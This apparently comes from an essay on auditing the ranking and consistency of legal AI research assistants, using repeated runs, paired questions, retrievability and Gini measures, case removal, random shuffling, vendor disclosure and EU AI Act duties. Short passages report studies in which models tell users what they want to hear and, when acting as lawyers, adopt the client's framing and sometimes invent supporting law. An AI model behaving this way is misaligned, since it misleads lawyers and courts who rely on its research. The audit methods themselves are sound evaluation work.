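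National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes an experiment that ran each legal task 1,000 times on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with settings chosen to make the answers as consistent as possible. On complex tasks that required finding and citing authorities, every model was consistent less than 26% of the time, even though a controlling statute or case should make answers to legal questions steadier. Newer models may do better.

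An audit should therefore compare the similarity between assistants with each assistant's similarity to itself. If two assistants each score 0.9 against themselves but 0.35 against each other, their searches really differ. If each scores only 0.4 against itself, most of the difference is chance. The audit also needs many runs. If an assistant cites *Ruiz*, the invented leaking-gutter case, in 40% of its answers, an estimate from ten runs could easily be off by 30 percentage points. With a hundred runs, that falls to about 10.

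Overlap doesn't measure quality, since two assistants can agree because they share a bias. Repeating the questions doesn't fix this, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested this with legal documents, putting 30 questions to each system twelve times. Jev gave the same answer all twelve times on 28 questions, and five of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet did so on 25 questions, and one of those answers was wrong.

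### Changing one thing in the question

An auditor can also ask one assistant two versions of a question that differ in a single respect. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) uses such pairs to test whether models tell users what they want to hear. Within each pair, only the user's stated stance changes, so any change in the answer can be attributed to the framing. The same design works for wording, the side the lawyer represents and jurisdiction, but what counts as a good result differs for each.

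The effect of wording is the easiest to judge. The law on "icy steps" and on a "frozen stoop" is the same, so the two questions should bring back the same cases, apart from variation between runs. If *Ruiz* appears in 15 of 20 answers to one and 3 of 20 to the other, how often it appears depends on the wording of the question.

The side represented is harder to audit, because a tenant's lawyer and a landlord's lawyer reasonably want different persuasive authorities. Both need to know the binding ones, though, so the useful measure is how often each binding case appears in results for the side it hurts. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of simulated legal consultations, gives reason to expect a problem. Models acting as lawyers tended to adopt the client's framing and then use their legal knowledge to support it, and they sometimes invented support. The test examined advice rather than search results,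 but an agent that writes its own searches could carry a client's framing into them.

An auditor can change the jurisdiction in a question and check whether the binding cases the assistant cites change as they should. *Place Matters* (2025) offers a template, having put the same legal scenarios to chatbots for different places, run every combination ten times, and graded the most frequent answer. An audit of ranking should keep all ten answers, because a case that appears in only three still gets some exposure. The most revealing results may come from states whose courts have never ruled on the question. If the assistant cites New York decisions for most of those states, it could help spread New York's rule.

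A paired test measures the whole product, so it can't show whether the search, the reranker or the model's rewriting of the question caused a difference.

### Repeating the questions after an update

Rankings change without notice. Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that Mart ran one query in four databases in 2013 and repeated it in 2016. Each service returned notably different results the second time, even though many of the newly listed cases had been in its database in 2013. One query isn't enough to tell how typical that was, but an auditor can use the same approach to distinguish changes in ranking from growth in the collection. This means ignoring every decision issued after the first round and checking whether the order of the older ones has changed by more than it does between two runs on the same day.

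AI products change far more often than the databases of 2013 did. *From Process to Evidence* observes that legal AI products change faster than researchers evaluate them, so each study covers only particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time. Repeating a fixed set of questions every month, and storing the date and the full list of cases each time, would be more useful than a larger study done once. The archive would show which cases each update had moved up or down the rankings.

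### Measuring exposure

Comparing lists shows whether results differ, but not whether a ranking gives a few cases most of the attention. For that, researchers use retrievability, which is how easily a search system finds a given document across many queries. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) gives the standard definition. For a document d, a set of queries Q and a cutoff c:

r(d) ∝ the sum, over every query q in Q, of f(rank of d for q, c)

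Here f is 1 if the document is among the first c results and 0 if it isn't. If *Ruiz* is in the first ten results for 3 out of 200 questions (1.5%) about falls on ice, its retrievability is 3. *T-Retrievability* uses a version without a sharp cutoff, in which a document scores higher the higher it ranks.

The Gini coefficient then summarises how unequal the exposure is:

G = (sum of the differences between every pair of cases) ÷ (number of cases × total slots)

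Suppose an auditor runs 50 searches and records the first two results of each, which makes 100 slots. Of five equally relevant cases, A appears in every search and takes 50 slots, B takes 25, C 15, D 10 and E none. The ten pairwise differences between these counts add up to 230, so the Gini coefficient is 230 ÷ (5 × 100) = 0.46. If each case had 20 slots, the coefficient would be zero. With five cases, it cannot exceed 0.8.

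The Gini doesn't show which cases get the most slots. It would still be 0.46 if E had 50 slots and A had none. It also depends on the queries. *T-Retrievability* used about 101,000 real questions from Microsoft's Bing search engine, whereas earlier researchers had mostly generated queries by picking words from the documents, and those queries are shorter than the ones people type. An outside auditor doesn't have the customer questions that a legal vendor has, but could use American appeal briefs, which usually list, in the lawyers' own words, the questions the court must decide.

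Part of an audit may not need queries if the system publishes its embeddings. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) showed that the positions of the embeddings alone could be used to predict which items an embedding system would struggle to retrieve. The paper covered general knowledge rather than law, but CourtListener's embeddings are free to download, so someone could try the method on American case law.

### When is concentration a fault?

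Unequal exposure can be what a lawyer needs. If case A is the state supreme court's ruling on ice, it should appear in every search about ice in that state. A ranking that rotated it with four lesser cases would have a lower Gini coefficient, because exposure would be more equal, but it would be less useful to the lawyer.

*Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), a survey, describes two standards of fairness that a developer can choose between. One gives every group of documents an equal opportunity to appear, and the other gives each group exposure in proportion to its average relevance. Legal retrieval should use something closer to the proportional standard, but the hard part is deciding how much exposure each case deserves.

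*T-Retrievability* partly addresses this by grouping similar queries and measuring inequality within each group, so that a document isn't penalised for being relevant to a popular subject. Grouping can reverse the finding that BM25 spreads exposure less evenly than Splade. With the questions split into 5,000 groups, the average Gini within groups was 0.29 for BM25 and 0.31 for Splade, making Splade the most unequal of the five methods. The order also changed with the number of groups, so an auditor should report results for several groupings.

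The auditor can also set a baseline from the features that ought to affect exposure, such as the court's level and the date. The table continues the invented example. Case A comes from the supreme court, so the baseline gives it all 50 of its slots. The other four cases come from the same appeals court and the same few years, so the baseline splits the remaining 50 slots equally among them. The last column splits those 50 in proportion to the four cases' citations instead.

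| Case | Court | Citations | Slots received | Expected from court and date | Expected with citations included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supreme court | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | Appeals court | 30 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| C | Appeals court | 15 | 15 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| D | Appeals court | 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| E | Appeals court | 5 | 0 | 12.5 | 4.2 |

Judged by court and date, B gets twice the exposure it should and E is shut out. Adding citation counts to the baseline removes B's excess. But the five cases are equally relevant, so B's lead may be the popularity effect, which a baseline that includes citations would hide. Citation counts can also reflect earlier rankings. An auditor should therefore report results against both baselines. The one without citations tests whether the ranking favours much-cited cases, and the one with them tests whether it favours particular cases for other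 reasons. Liu and colleagues used citation counts for the second purpose, to check that their method did more than find famous cases.

### Removing a result

A vendor can test whether an answer depends on one case by removing that case and running the question again. Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks whether the landlord is liable, and the assistant says yes in 18 of 20 runs when *Ruiz* is available and in 5 of 20 when it isn't. The conclusion then depends largely on a single search result. If the assistant reaches the same conclusion without *Ruiz* by citing another case, the ranking has affected the citation but not the advice.

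The vendor has to hide the case for the whole session, not just delete it from the first list, because an agent may search again and find it through a later opinion. Hiding it doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The test also shows only that the answer changed, not which version is right, so a lawyer has to read both.

Users can run a crude audit themselves. LawNext reports that Vincent AI let researchers untick sources and regenerate the answer from the rest. Yao and colleagues kept the past cases in place but reversed their recorded outcomes. A vendor could do the same, but only on test questions.

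*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with and without research tools on 413 American legal research questions written by practising lawyers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the answers completely right when it had web search, CourtListener's case search and tools for reading documents, and 8.7% when it had none of them. Removing the tools lowered scores by an average of 22.5 percentage points across the 13 models. The answers therefore depended heavily on what the models retrieved, but the experiment couldn't show how much they depended on the order of the results.

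### Shuffling the order

The most direct way to find out whether lawyers follow a ranking is to vary the order at random. A good precedent in economics is the weekly list of new papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, emails to more than 23,000 subscribers in an order that depends on random factors. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found in *It's Good to be First* that readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and cite the paper at the top of the list over the following two years. Further down, a lower position reduced views and downloads but not citations, though the last paper also got extra attention.

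Those readers were experts looking for papers in their own field, so expertise does not prevent the effect. It could be smaller in law, though, because they were browsing new work, while a lawyer is trying to answer a question and has an opponent looking for mistakes.

A vendor could run the test on users who agree to it. To avoid giving anyone a worse list, it could shuffle only results with nearly equal scores and never move a binding case down. It would then record which cases people opened, saved and put into a draft. If lawyers cite the case in a lower position 5% of the time and the case at the top 6.5% of the time, the vendor would need about 3,800 searches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large vendor could probably collect that many quickly. The test can't measure what happens to a case that never makes the list, and volunteers may be more careful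 than other users.

Random order might also serve as a remedy. The same researchers' summary on VoxEU, an economics site, lists it as a simple solution. If a dozen cases would support a sentence equally well, random order would spread the citations among them. It would also make it slightly harder for opposing lawyers to start from the same authorities.

### Following citations in court records

None of these tests shows whether ranking changes which cases courts cite. For that, researchers would have to compare briefs and opinions from before and after firms or courts adopted a tool, with those that had not yet adopted it as a comparison group, as the study of Indian Kanoon did. For each legal issue, they could measure how concentrated the citations are, how old the cited cases are, how often opposing briefs cite the same cases, and how many of the cases cited in the briefs also appear in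 the opinion.

Half the firms surveyed in 2026 had already deployed Westlaw Advantage, so fewer firms without it remain for comparison each year. Early adopters also differ from late ones, firms use several tools at once, and a brief doesn't show which tool found a case.

Updates to a ranking may offer a cleaner test. Suppose a monthly archive shows that an update moved *Ruiz* from fourth place to fortieth and left a similar case where it was. If briefs then cite *Ruiz* less often and the other case as much as before, the ranking is a likely cause. Researchers would need hundreds of such pairs, because most cases get few citations. The Irish Wikipedia trial had 77 pairs, and its overall result was only marginally significant. Court records also omit arguments that lawyers never made because they didn't find the supporting case.

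### What gets in the way

Vendors control access to their tools, and their contracts can prohibit automated searching. When Stanford researchers first tested legal AI tools in 2024, Thomson Reuters refused several requests for access to its AI-Assisted Research product, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only how-to guides and similar material. After critics objected that this left out the main product, the researchers tested it in a second version of the study.

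Results may also depend on the user. A system that learns from what lawyers open could show two firms different cases, so an auditor needs to use new accounts with fixed settings and record both. This audit still wouldn't show what an established customer sees.

The hardest problem is that there is no agreed list of the cases each question should retrieve. For *Legal Research Bench*, 15 lawyers wrote and reviewed the questions, each with a list of six sources on average and 23 at most. Each question took about four hours of lawyers' time, or roughly 1,650 hours in total. Even then, the lawyers who checked a sample of the grading agreed on only about 83% of the items.

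The benchmark could still support a ranking audit. Drozdov and colleagues released the software that runs the test, so a researcher could keep the model fixed, reorder the case search results before they reach it, and count how many of the listed sources the answer cites. They published only five of the questions, to keep the rest out of training data, so an outsider would have to write new ones or ask them to run the test. They also ran each model only once per question, which is too few runs to compare two rankings.

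E-discovery, the search through a party's documents for evidence, offers a partial solution. *From Process to Evidence* describes it as having well-established methods for assessing reliability. An auditor can estimate how many relevant cases a search missed, without knowing them all, by having lawyers read a random sample of what the search left out, as Blair and Maron did with STAIRS. The sample would have to come from cases on roughly the right subject, since almost none of ten million opinions bear on any one question.

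Audits also need funding and auditors who are free to publish the results. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) reports an argument by Neel Guha and colleagues that the lack of information about legal AI is largely an institutional problem, because tests are expensive, the data are confidential, and the testers have their own interests. Where there is enough money, they suggest having a neutral public body run the tests, and point to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already tests facial recognition systems. Where there isn't, they would focus on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask a chatbot instead of a lawyer.

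### Disclosure

Vendors could make many of these audits easier, or unnecessary, by describing their rankings. Mart argues for "algorithmic accountability", meaning that vendors should tell researchers in general terms what a search algorithm favours, which she thinks they can do without giving away trade secrets. To show the effect a hidden setting can have, she cites Amazon, where a technician changed one label from "false" to "true" and 57,000 books, many on gay and lesbian subjects or health, vanished from search results. The books' authors noticed, but a lawyer whose results omit a case has no similar way of finding out, because judges don't monitor whether their opinions appear in searches.

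Two services went further and let users change the ranking. According to Above the Law, CaseFinder, a research service for Virginia law, had sliders for four factors: search-word density, age, precedence and "enhanced precedence". Fastcase 7 had seven sliders, including one for a case's authoritativeness and one for how often people had read, printed or emailed it. A lawyer can do a small audit at no cost by setting authoritativeness to zero and searching again, which shows which cases ranked high because of their standing rather than their text. But the lawyer has to know that the sliders exist and have time to use them, so the vendor's default settings still matter most.

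Open-source ranking allows closer inspection. Free Law Project publishes the code for CourtListener, so anyone can read how the site orders results and run the same search with different settings. Liu and colleagues also published their full scoring formula and the values they chose. Reading the code reveals less when a trained model does the scoring, because nobody can find a preference for self-contained summaries by looking at millions of numbers. An auditor would still have to run queries, but could run as many as needed on a private copy without asking permission.

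A vendor that won't publish its code could let an inspector check specific promises. To show that their system wasn't using the test answers, Liu and colleagues blanked out the citations in the test judgments, rebuilt the index, and confirmed that the resulting files were identical. An inspector could use the same method to check a vendor's promise not to rank cases by customers' clicks. The vendor would delete the click records and rebuild the index, and the ranking should not change.

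### What the EU and the courts require

The list of high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), includes AI systems meant "to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and the law". Providers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce risks, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Regulators could learn a good deal about ranking from that documentation, though the Act doesn't require providers to publish all of it.

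These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared.

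The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, would make it hard for providers to keep tools sold to judges out of the high-risk category. A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the output materially influences how someone examines an individual case. A ranking that determines which precedents a judge reads seems to have that influence. The Commission would also assess linked components together, including AI agents, so a vendor couldn't avoid the rules by separating the search from the model that writes the answer.

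According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines exclude tools for lawyers from the category because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The guidelines won't be binding, and another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, if the exclusion stands, the Act will cover judges' own searches but not the searches lawyers run for the briefs from which many judges get their authorities.

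Guidance from courts and the legal profession is mainly about checking AI output. LLRX (2026), a site on legal research and technology, describes verifying AI research as an ethical mandate for lawyers. A 2025 California rule requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on it, and staff must take reasonable steps to verify what the AI produces. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, advises against using AI chatbots to find new information that the judge can't verify independently, and warns that their view of the law is often based heavily on American law. None of this guidance requires vendors to explain how their products rank cases.
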